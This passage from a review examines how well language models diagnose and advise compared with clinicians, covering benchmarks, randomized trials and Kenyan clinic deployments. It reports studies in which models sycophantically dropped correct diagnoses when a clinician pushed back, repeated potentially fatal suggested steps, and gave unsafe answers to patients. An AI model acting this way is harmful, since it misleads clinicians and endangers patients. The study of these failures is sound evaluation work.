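The new score, PrIME-LLM, is meant to reward models that do well at every stage. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five domains (the four stages and a set of miscellaneous questions) on five axes that spread out from a central point. They join the points into a polygon and divide its area by that of a perfect model's polygon. With accuracies $r_1$ to $r_5$ in order around the plot, this works out to

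$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.64. (Gemini 1.5 Flash is the weakest model according to the abstract, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is the weakest according to the results section.) Rao and colleagues argue that the wider spread reveals differences that accuracy alone does not.

Most of the extra spread seems to come from multiplying accuracies. A model with the same accuracy in all five domains scores the square of that accuracy, so accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. The models rank almost the same on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

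The formula also does little to penalize uneven scores. A model that scores 0.75 on differential diagnosis, 0.80 on testing, 0.95 on final diagnosis and 0.90 on the other two domains averages 0.86. Its PrIME-LLM score is 0.74, the same as for a model that scores 0.86 in every domain, because the two weak domains are next to each other on the plot, which cancels the penalty. Anyone choosing a model for early diagnosis would learn more from the differential score alone.

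### How far a new fact should shift a diagnosis

A script concordance test examines the claim about uncertainty more directly. Each item gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new fact. The test-taker rates how much the fact should change belief in the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. Answers are scored by their agreement with a panel of experts rather than against a single right answer. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes this scoring as a way to reflect how much real practice varies.

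In the usual scoring method, an answer's score is the number of panelists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose a woman has sudden chest pain, the hypothesis is a clot in the lung, and the new fact is that she takes hay fever tablets. If eight of ten panelists choose 0 and two choose +1, 0 earns a full point, +1 earns a quarter and +2 earns nothing.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, and the version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's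 o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

The models did worst when the new fact was irrelevant. About 30% of the questions contained such a fact, and the models treated it as significant roughly 90% of the time, McCoy told the student newspaper The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*). McCoy said the newer reasoning models were especially prone to this error. Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, quotes the paper's finding that reasoning models "Underused the 0 response" (no change). These models also chose the ends of the scale too often.

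This seems to conflict with the test by Cai and colleagues, in which large models mostly ignored irrelevant sentences scattered through a case. The difference may arise because a script concordance item gives the model one fact and has it judge what that fact changes, which implies that it changes something. But the people who took the script concordance test saw the same cue, so the cue can't explain why attending physicians did better.

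The scoring method may explain part of the experts' lead. Experts set the answer key, so an attending physician gets credit for thinking like other attending physicians, whether or not they are right. If "irrelevant" means that the panel chose 0, the scoring partly guarantees the experts' success on those questions. Extreme answers also score poorly, because panels seldom agree on them. A prompt that told a model to avoid −2 and +2 might therefore raise its score without improving its reasoning. Small panels would make the key even noisier. *ER-Reason* (2025), which applies the format to emergency cases, uses three emergency physicians, although the traditional method calls for a large panel.

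The results are also weaker evidence against reasoning training than they first appear, because o3, a reasoning model, came first, ahead of the non-reasoning model GPT-4o. The models' failure to recognize irrelevant facts looks real, and it is one of the few differences between models and people found by giving both the same test, though the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Tests on which models match or beat physicians

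On hard diagnostic cases, however, models often do better than physicians. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compare physicians with AI. The table shows five, published in 2025 and 2026.

| Task | Physicians | Model | Physicians' result | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 difficult published cases, right diagnosis among ten | 20 internists | PaLM 2 (fine-tuned) | 44.4% | 59.1% |
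| 159 text consultations with actors, right diagnosis listed first | 20 in primary care | PaLM 2 (fine-tuned) | 66% | 78% |
| Consultations with actors, with skin photos and ECGs, right diagnosis among three | 19 in primary care | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 80% |
| 76 emergency patients at triage, exact or close diagnosis | 2 attending physicians | o1 | 55.3% (the better one) | 67.1% |
| 311 hospital records, right diagnosis | 10 from three specialties | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 78.1% | 87.8% |

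All these models are obsolete, so current ones may have a larger lead. The physicians in the consultations were at a disadvantage because they had to use text chat, which was unfamiliar to them, and couldn't examine anyone. The hospital records came from real patients, but a program generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries. In that study, the physicians requested only 38.3% of the relevant procedures and the AI system only 53.5%.

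The emergency cases are from a 2026 *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues, who used either o1, the model that had proposed the forehead cuff, or its preview version (accounts differ). The physicians and the model worked from the same patients' records. At triage, the model's 67.1% was 51 of the 76 patients and the better physician's 55.3% was 42, a lead of nine patients. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that the lead was no longer statistically significant at admission, when the full workup was available.

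Brodeur and colleagues also ran five other experiments. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. On management questions, the model scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. This gap is hard to interpret because the physicians' scores in all five experiments came from earlier publications, which used different cases and graders.

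In this study the model's advantage over physicians was largest at triage, when it had the least information. Rao and colleagues found that models performed worst at the same stage. Both can be true because triage is hard for physicians too, so a model can do worse there than later in the case and still do better than a physician.

The scoring rules also reward opposite habits. A test that gives credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of ten favors long lists, and a model can easily fill all ten places. The strict rule in the staged vignettes counts any extra condition as a failure. A model that lists every plausible disease could therefore look better than physicians on the first test and incompetent on the second. Neither test measures the burden a long list creates in a clinic, where someone has to order, pay for and undergo medical tests to rule out the extra diagnoses.

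Results from everyday medicine are mixed as well. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which used cases from Kenya, raters gave clinicians an average of 2.86 out of 5 for following guidelines and gave the LLMs between 4.25 and 4.72. They also rated clinicians lower for avoiding harm. Some of the gap may be due to models writing long, tidy answers, while busy clinicians often write short notes that can leave out steps they would take anyway.

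Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, gave a Chinese qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound to three models and two physicians in March and April 2026. A chief physician with over 15 years of experience got 89.6% of the 125 questions right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 85.6%, and a less senior physician got 80.0%. On the 20 questions based on a clinical vignette, the chief physician got 19 right, while the models got between 12 and 14.

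The group concludes that models know the facts but can't yet reason clinically. That conclusion rests on one exceptional physician, because the other got only 13 of the 20 vignettes right, about the same as the models. The reported significance of the gap between 19 and 14 is also doubtful, because the exact version of the group's test can't give a p-value below 0.06 for those scores on 20 shared questions. On the exam's 47 questions in linked series, where information arrives in steps, the models scored 89% to 96%. They should have done badly on these if they couldn't reason about a developing case.

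Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that diagnosing from written information is only a small part of most doctors' work. Somebody has to examine the patient, notice what matters and write it down before a model can do as well as these studies suggest.

### How often clinicians are wrong

The physicians' scores in these studies give one measure of human error. Physicians working from hospital records got 21.9% of the diagnoses wrong. At triage, the better of the two emergency physicians missed the diagnosis in 44.7% of cases. But the researchers had chosen the cases for a test, and a triage diagnosis is only provisional.

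The rate is lower in ordinary practice because most visits involve no diagnostic puzzle. In 2014, Hardeep Singh and colleagues combined three studies of American medical records and estimated that about 5% of adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. They defined an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available at the time.

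A model's error rate on difficult questions shouldn't be compared with that 5%. An LLM that gets 20% of hard journal cases wrong may be much better than a physician, and one that gets 5% of routine visits wrong may be much worse. A fair comparison uses the same patients for both and weighs the harm each error does. NOHARM, a benchmark described in the *Nature Medicine* supplement, covers part of this. It uses 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The worst of 31 models made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases.

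### Which differences in kind are established

A common summary is that clinicians anchor on a first impression, get tired and forget things, while models miss physical impossibilities, accept invented facts and rarely decline to answer. Some of these claims are based on tests given to both groups, and the rest combine results about models with general knowledge about people.

| Error | Did both groups take the same test? | Basis |
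|---|---|---|
| Treating an irrelevant fact as significant | Yes | Script concordance questions |
| Answering confidently instead of declining | Yes | Radiology cases with a penalty for confident errors |
| Missing a physical impossibility | Yes, but with only five physicians | mARC-QA |
| Misjudging risk by two classes | Yes, but with only 30 cases | Heart-risk vignettes |
| Accepting an invented test or sign | No | Models only |
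| Keeping a diagnosis after the decisive finding changes | No | Models only (MedEinst) |
| Getting tired or forgetting | No | General knowledge |

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* shows why an average can be misleading. Eight clinicians and 11 models sorted patients into three classes of heart risk. The researchers measured agreement with the reference answers using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It counts an error of two classes four times as heavily as an error of one. The pooled clinicians scored 0.52, and five of the models equalled or beat that. Individual clinicians ranged from 0.15, barely better than chance, to 0.93. Several models put patients two classes away from the right one, which no clinician did. If a model places a patient at the highest risk in the lowest class, that patient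 may go without treatment, even if the model's average is good.

The entry on physical impossibilities is less certain than the forehead cuff example suggests. The physicians who took mARC-QA missed a third of the questions, and four later models roughly matched them. Some of the models' errors do seem distinctively strange, since even a tired physician is very unlikely to recommend a cuff for the forehead. But nobody has counted how often each group makes errors that the other would rarely make.

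The contrast between models and clinicians is an inference for cases with invented details. Most physicians would probably question a blood test they had never heard of, but they work with unfamiliar abbreviations every day, and some might assume the test was new. Giving the 300 cases with invented details to a group of physicians would settle the question. The claim that anchoring is a specifically human weakness is no better supported. In about half of the MedEinst pairs where GPT-5 got the original case right, it kept the same diagnosis for the altered case, which would look like anchoring in a physician.

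Unlike clinicians, models don't tire, so a model processes its thousandth case of the day the same way as its first. But it can still be inconsistent. Shuffling the answer options changed Grok 4's score on mARC-QA by 11 points, and few physicians would be so sensitive to the order of a list.

Models tend not to ask clarifying questions, just as they tend not to decline to answer. Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues developed BODHI, a framework that makes a model look for context and express doubt. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that with BODHI, one model went from asking an appropriate clarifying question less than 8% of the time to 97%, and another went from never asking one to about 74%. These figures don't cover needless questions, which may also have become more common, as needless objections did with warning prompts.

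### Errors that different models share

If models and clinicians err in different ways, each can catch some of the other's mistakes. A second model might give a hospital the same protection for less money, but only if it gets different cases wrong than the first model does.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 100 questions in English and Turkish on February 17 and 18, 2026. Half of the questions were new, and the models did about as well on those as on the published ones. Of the 1,000 answers, 977 were right. The 23 errors were on 12 questions. Five of these questions had more than one error, and for each of the five, all the wrong answers were the same.

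One of the two hardest questions asked for the smallest human chromosome. The wrong answers all named chromosome 22, which fits the traditional numbering by size, but chromosome 21 contains less DNA. The other hard question was about a woman whose mother carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. She therefore had a one-in-two chance of being a carrier herself, but she also had three unaffected sons. A carrier has a one-in-eight chance of having three unaffected sons, so Bayes' rule gives

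$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac18}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac18 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac19$$

Half of the ten answers to this question were wrong, and all of the wrong ones gave the same incorrect figure.

The evidence that different companies' models share errors is weaker than "all five questions" suggests, because each model answered every question twice, once per language. The published counts by model and language imply that on at least one of the five questions, both errors came from one model that gave the same wrong answer again in Turkish. On the two hardest questions, at least three different models must have made the same error, but a tempting wrong option may fully explain this. Geneticists might also choose chromosome 22, but none took the test. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

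Their warning about second opinions is still sound in principle. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a clinician reviews only the cases where the models disagree.

| | Errors unrelated | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 cases | 50 cases |
| Cases on which the models agree | up to 820 | 900 |
| Errors among the agreed answers | up to 10 (1.2%) | 50 (5.6%) |

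The second column assumes that the models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model exposes at least 90 of the first one's 100 mistakes. If half of the errors are shared, it exposes only 50, and the models' agreement makes the other 50 look more trustworthy. Checking whether a single model gives the same answer across repeated samples has the same weakness.

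How much the errors of real models overlap is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one popular leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. But *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models with similar accuracy disagree on 16% to 38% of questions in general tests of reasoning and knowledge. Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key, as Nananukul and Kejriwal found when all twelve of their models missed the same exam questions.

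The genetics results are also somewhat reassuring. The counts imply that at least one of the five models answered each question correctly in each language, so a hospital that consulted all five would have seen a disagreement whenever one was wrong. If it had consulted only two, it could have received the same wrong answer from both.

A physician is probably a better check on a model than another model is, though there is little direct evidence for this. DeepSeek-R1 did as well on the 20 mARC-QA questions that most of the physicians missed as it did on the whole set, as would be expected if its errors were largely unrelated to theirs.

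## Trials and field studies of models in use

A model's wrong answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it, and in hospitals and clinics a clinician is supposed to catch it first. In trials, physicians caught some errors, acted on others, and ignored much sound advice. In Kenyan clinics, outside reviewers judged that clinicians made fewer errors with a model's help, but the patients' health did not clearly improve.

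### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

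The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 for the leading diagnosis.

These averages understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If those physicians matched the first group on the unaltered cases, they got about 62% of the cases with planted errors right. About 70% of the participants consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only the participants who consulted it, wrong advice caused them to miss the diagnosis in roughly four cases out of ten.

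Twenty hours of training was not enough to prevent this. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it, and it didn't test warnings. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without a model. The tool was wrong in half of all cases. Errors would be rarer in practice, but physicians might also be less alert to them after weeks of good advice.

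*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results from a study of the ordinary errors of a working tool. The tool, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer, generated by Llama 4 Scout, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

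The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the physician had been right at first, and in 17 of the 48 the physician gave up the right answer. Wrong advice therefore replaced a right answer in 2.3% of all decisions, while right advice corrected a wrong answer in 15%. (Physicians lost 23 right answers in total, so they seem to have dropped six that CORA had confirmed.)

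Whether physicians followed CORA depended heavily on what they thought of its citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The table suggests that a citation that seemed to fit made physicians more likely to accept CORA's answer, whether or not the answer was right. But physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may have read its citations more generously. Showing citations to a random half of the physicians would settle this. The study also had no group that looked at each question twice without the tool, and the second look alone might have improved accuracy a little.

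Explanations don't seem to solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Good advice that physicians leave out

Besides following bad advice, physicians can fail to benefit from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. Two later trials summarized in *AI Consilium* were more encouraging. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better management decisions but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, a model's opinion helped both as a first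 opinion and as a second one. Physicians with a model did not reliably outperform the model alone in either trial.

A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which presents the NOHARM benchmark of specialist consultations, includes a randomized study of 101 American physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two with only conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool allowed.

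Physicians wrote modestly better plans when they had access to AI, but their plans still scored below those of the best models alone. Physicians who used a chatbot exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. GPT-5.4 often made appropriate suggestions that physicians did not include in their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own.

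Some of this unused advice may be less useful than the scores indicate. The graders compared each plan with a long list of actions that specialists had rated, and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a physician might consider too obvious to write down. Plans apparently lost no points for suggestions that weren't on the list, so longer plans had an advantage.

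### How a clinician's opinion steers the model

Physicians who consult a model often tell it which diagnosis they have in mind. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026), Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured how this affects the model's answer. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 20 runs per case.

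Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps by itself. It then received the same case with a clinician's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert version of the opinion included the right diagnosis in its list. The misleading version omitted that diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might choose, some of them dangerous.

With the expert opinion, the models' lists included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain is copying, because the answer was in the prompt. The misleading opinion lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5's rate fell from 75.5% to 65.1% with reasoning turned off, but by less than five points with it on. Gemini 3 Pro's rate barely changed.

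The models also repeated next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once in its 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 27 such steps, so small differences between models mean little.

Lopez and colleagues then had the simulated clinician argue with the model about its diagnosis.

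| Model | Model wrong, clinician argues for the right diagnosis: model switches | Model right, clinician argues for a plausible wrong one: model switches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |

GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to nearly every argument, good or bad. With reasoning on, GPT-5 kept its diagnosis against most bad arguments but also against most good ones, so it would be hard to correct. Giving reasons didn't always make the clinician more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a right diagnosis in 43% of runs when the clinician explained the wrong one, and in 74% when the clinician simply asserted it. The pattern was reversed for GPT-5 with reasoning off, which switched 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and about 17% when the clinician gave none.

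A clinician and a model can confirm each other's mistake in this way. The clinician forms a wrong first impression and types it into the prompt. The model adopts it and presents it as its own analysis, and the clinician takes the agreement as independent support. Suppose a physician's first diagnosis is right 60% of the time, and a colleague who examines the case separately would agree with 80% of the right diagnoses and 10% of the wrong ones. If the colleague agrees, the chance that the physician is right becomes

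$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.92$$

Now replace the colleague with a model that agrees with every right diagnosis and 97% of the wrong ones, roughly as GPT-4o did:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.97} \approx 0.61$$

A model's agreement with a physician is almost no evidence that the physician is right, but it looks just like a colleague's. A physician who cancels a scan because the model agreed is worse off than one who never asked it.

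Simple changes to the prompt can help. When the clinician's opinion began with a statement of low confidence, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash returned to the correct diagnoses they had abandoned, and expert opinions remained just as useful. But a physician who is confidently wrong won't volunteer such a statement, so the software would have to add it every time. The prompts that Lopez and colleagues tried did not reliably reduce how often GPT-5 repeated potentially fatal steps, which was 41% without them and between 37% and 52% with them.

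Keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs worked better on average. It cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones. With GPT-4o, the filter left in 30% of the potentially fatal steps because the model repeated them in most of its runs.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o and put it into the clinics' electronic record system. Three studies have evaluated it.

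The first study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), covers an early version of the system that gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 cases, that advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the records.

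Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice from this version. If the true rate was 7.8%, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards. A hospital that relies on its vendor's audit should ask how the auditors defined harm.

The second version reads the notes in the background and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had this version with 49 who didn't, over nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

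Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

Error rates that high suggest that the raters applied a strict standard, and two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. Still, the group with the tool was less likely to prescribe the wrong medication, which is harder to attribute to note-taking.

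In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the other patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. The median visit was about three minutes longer with the tool.

AI Consult's green tick matters most for confident wrong answers, because it gives the clinician no alert to prompt a second look. When the tool's last response on the diagnosis was green, the raters still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, compared with 46.2% when it was red. Some of the errors counted in the 20.5% must reflect disagreement among raters, but a clinician who read green as "correct" would still be wrong fairly often.

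### Fewer errors, but similar outcomes

The third study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was a randomized trial that measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the other group.

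After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not establish a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other.

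Experts again rated the AI Consult group's notes better for both diagnosis and treatment plan, but outcomes weren't clearly better. This may be because most patients with a fever or a cough recover whatever the clinician does, and only about 2% had a treatment failure that the tool could have prevented. Some of the improvement in the notes may also have been in the writing alone.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 42 of these could have involved unsafe or inappropriate advice, so clinicians rejected good alerts far more often than they accepted bad ones.

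Clinicians may not have resisted every kind of error equally. A red alert interrupts a clinician who already has a plan, which makes it easy to reject. A false green tick requires no action, so clinicians don't resist it. The panel reviewed only red alerts, so it did not check for false green ticks.

The trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospitalizations, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. Detecting a modest difference in events this rare would have required more than 100,000 patients. Individual cases may show effects that the averages miss. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer said she would have missed it without AI Consult.

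### Members of the public

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to check its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek care. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use any source they liked.

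Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models could evidently identify the conditions, so most of the loss came from the conversation. A person may leave out an important symptom or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. All three models are now obsolete, and newer ones may ask better questions, but tests on complete written cases can't show whether they do.

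For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 common questions in late 2024, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Physicians judged the 888 replies and considered 21.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 43.2% (Llama) of each chatbot's answers problematic, and 5% to 13% unsafe.

Often the question left out a fact that changed the right answer, and that fact could be as ordinary as a baby's age. A high fever is an emergency in a baby under three months old, so a good reply has to ask the age or state the exception. Only one physician judged each question, and no physicians wrote answers for comparison, so the rates are rough.

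### How an average hides edge cases

None of these studies reports results for edge cases separately, and a model can score well on average while doing poorly on them. For example, if 20 of a clinic's 1,000 cases are edge cases, a model that gets 96% of the ordinary cases and 50% of the edge cases right would still be about 95% accurate overall.

| | Cases | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 96% | 39.2 |
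| Edge | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 95.1% | 49.2 |

Overall accuracy is less than one percentage point below accuracy on ordinary cases, even though edge cases make up 2% of the total and cause a fifth of the errors. An update could lower accuracy on edge cases without anyone noticing. If accuracy rose to 97% on ordinary cases and fell to 25% on edge cases, overall accuracy would still rise to 95.6%, but edge cases would cause a third of the errors.

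These errors are less likely to reach patients when they are easy to spot. Almost any clinician would reject a suggestion to use a blood pressure cuff on the forehead. A wrong diagnosis that fits every finding except one the model overlooked is much more likely to reach the patient, especially if the clinician overlooked it too. A hospital therefore needs to know how many of a model's errors its own staff would catch, as well as how many the model makes.

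A random sample of past cases is an inefficient way to measure a model's accuracy on edge cases. If 2% of cases are edge cases, a test on 200 cases would include about four. A hospital needs about 100 edge cases to measure accuracy on them to within ten points either way, which would take a random sample of around 5,000. Collecting them deliberately, from incident reports and from cases where the first diagnosis turned out to be wrong, takes much less work.

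### What this means for deployment

The tools seem best suited to checking work a clinician has already done, as AI Consult does, and to suggesting diagnoses or next steps that the clinician can verify quickly. The physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues could have benefited from more such suggestions. The evidence is weakest for letting a model make the final decision or replacing a patient's visit with a chatbot.

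It is less clear whether the clinician should commit to an opinion first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did better with the model than with conventional resources, whether they gave their opinion before or after seeing the model's. The physicians in the CORA study all committed first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's opinion before telling it the clinician's, at least for models that agree easily. But a clinician who reads the model's opinion before forming one may get stuck on it.

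A procedure that protects both would be:

1. The clinician records a diagnosis without showing it to the model.
2. The model receives the findings and produces its own list.
3. The clinician compares the two and, if they differ, goes back to the patient or asks a colleague.

No trial described here has tested exactly this procedure, and it takes time that a busy clinic may not have. It also can't make the model fully independent of clinicians, because they choose what to write down. A physician who suspects anxiety may never mention a swollen calf, and the model will then miss the clot too. AI Consult doesn't follow the procedure because it has to read the clinician's diagnosis to check it. Adding a separate request without the diagnosis would be cheap, since the model's estimated cost in the trial was about four cents per patient.

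Before switching a tool on, a hospital can run it in what Penda calls shadow mode, where the software records its alerts but doesn't show them to anyone. This shows how often the tool would interrupt clinicians, and how often it would have been right, without risk to patients. The hospital could also test it on local edge cases, each paired with an ordinary version, to check that it doesn't flag everything. The hospital should repeat these tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

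Monitoring a tool in use has to cover clinicians' responses as well as the model's advice. At first, visits in Penda's AI Consult group ended with an unresolved red alert about as often as visits in the group that couldn't see the alerts (35% to 40%). The AI Consult group's share fell to 20% after Penda fixed delays in the software, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The fall in diagnostic errors became statistically significant only in this later period. But pressure to clear alerts could lead clinicians to accept wrong ones, so a hospital should review a sample of accepted advice and green ticks, not only the alerts that clinicians overrode.

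Over the longer term, clinicians may lose skills they no longer practice. According to Medical Economics, researchers have already documented this among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If the same happens with diagnosis, clinicians will become less able to catch the tool's errors as they rely on it more.

### Software that a clinician can review

American law gives considerable weight to that human check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports a health professional's decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on the exemption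 for some tools that give only a single recommendation.

The European Union has no comparable exemption for software that a clinician can review. Its medical device regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, which requires an outside assessment, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for human oversight and mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so a hospital should check which duties currently apply.

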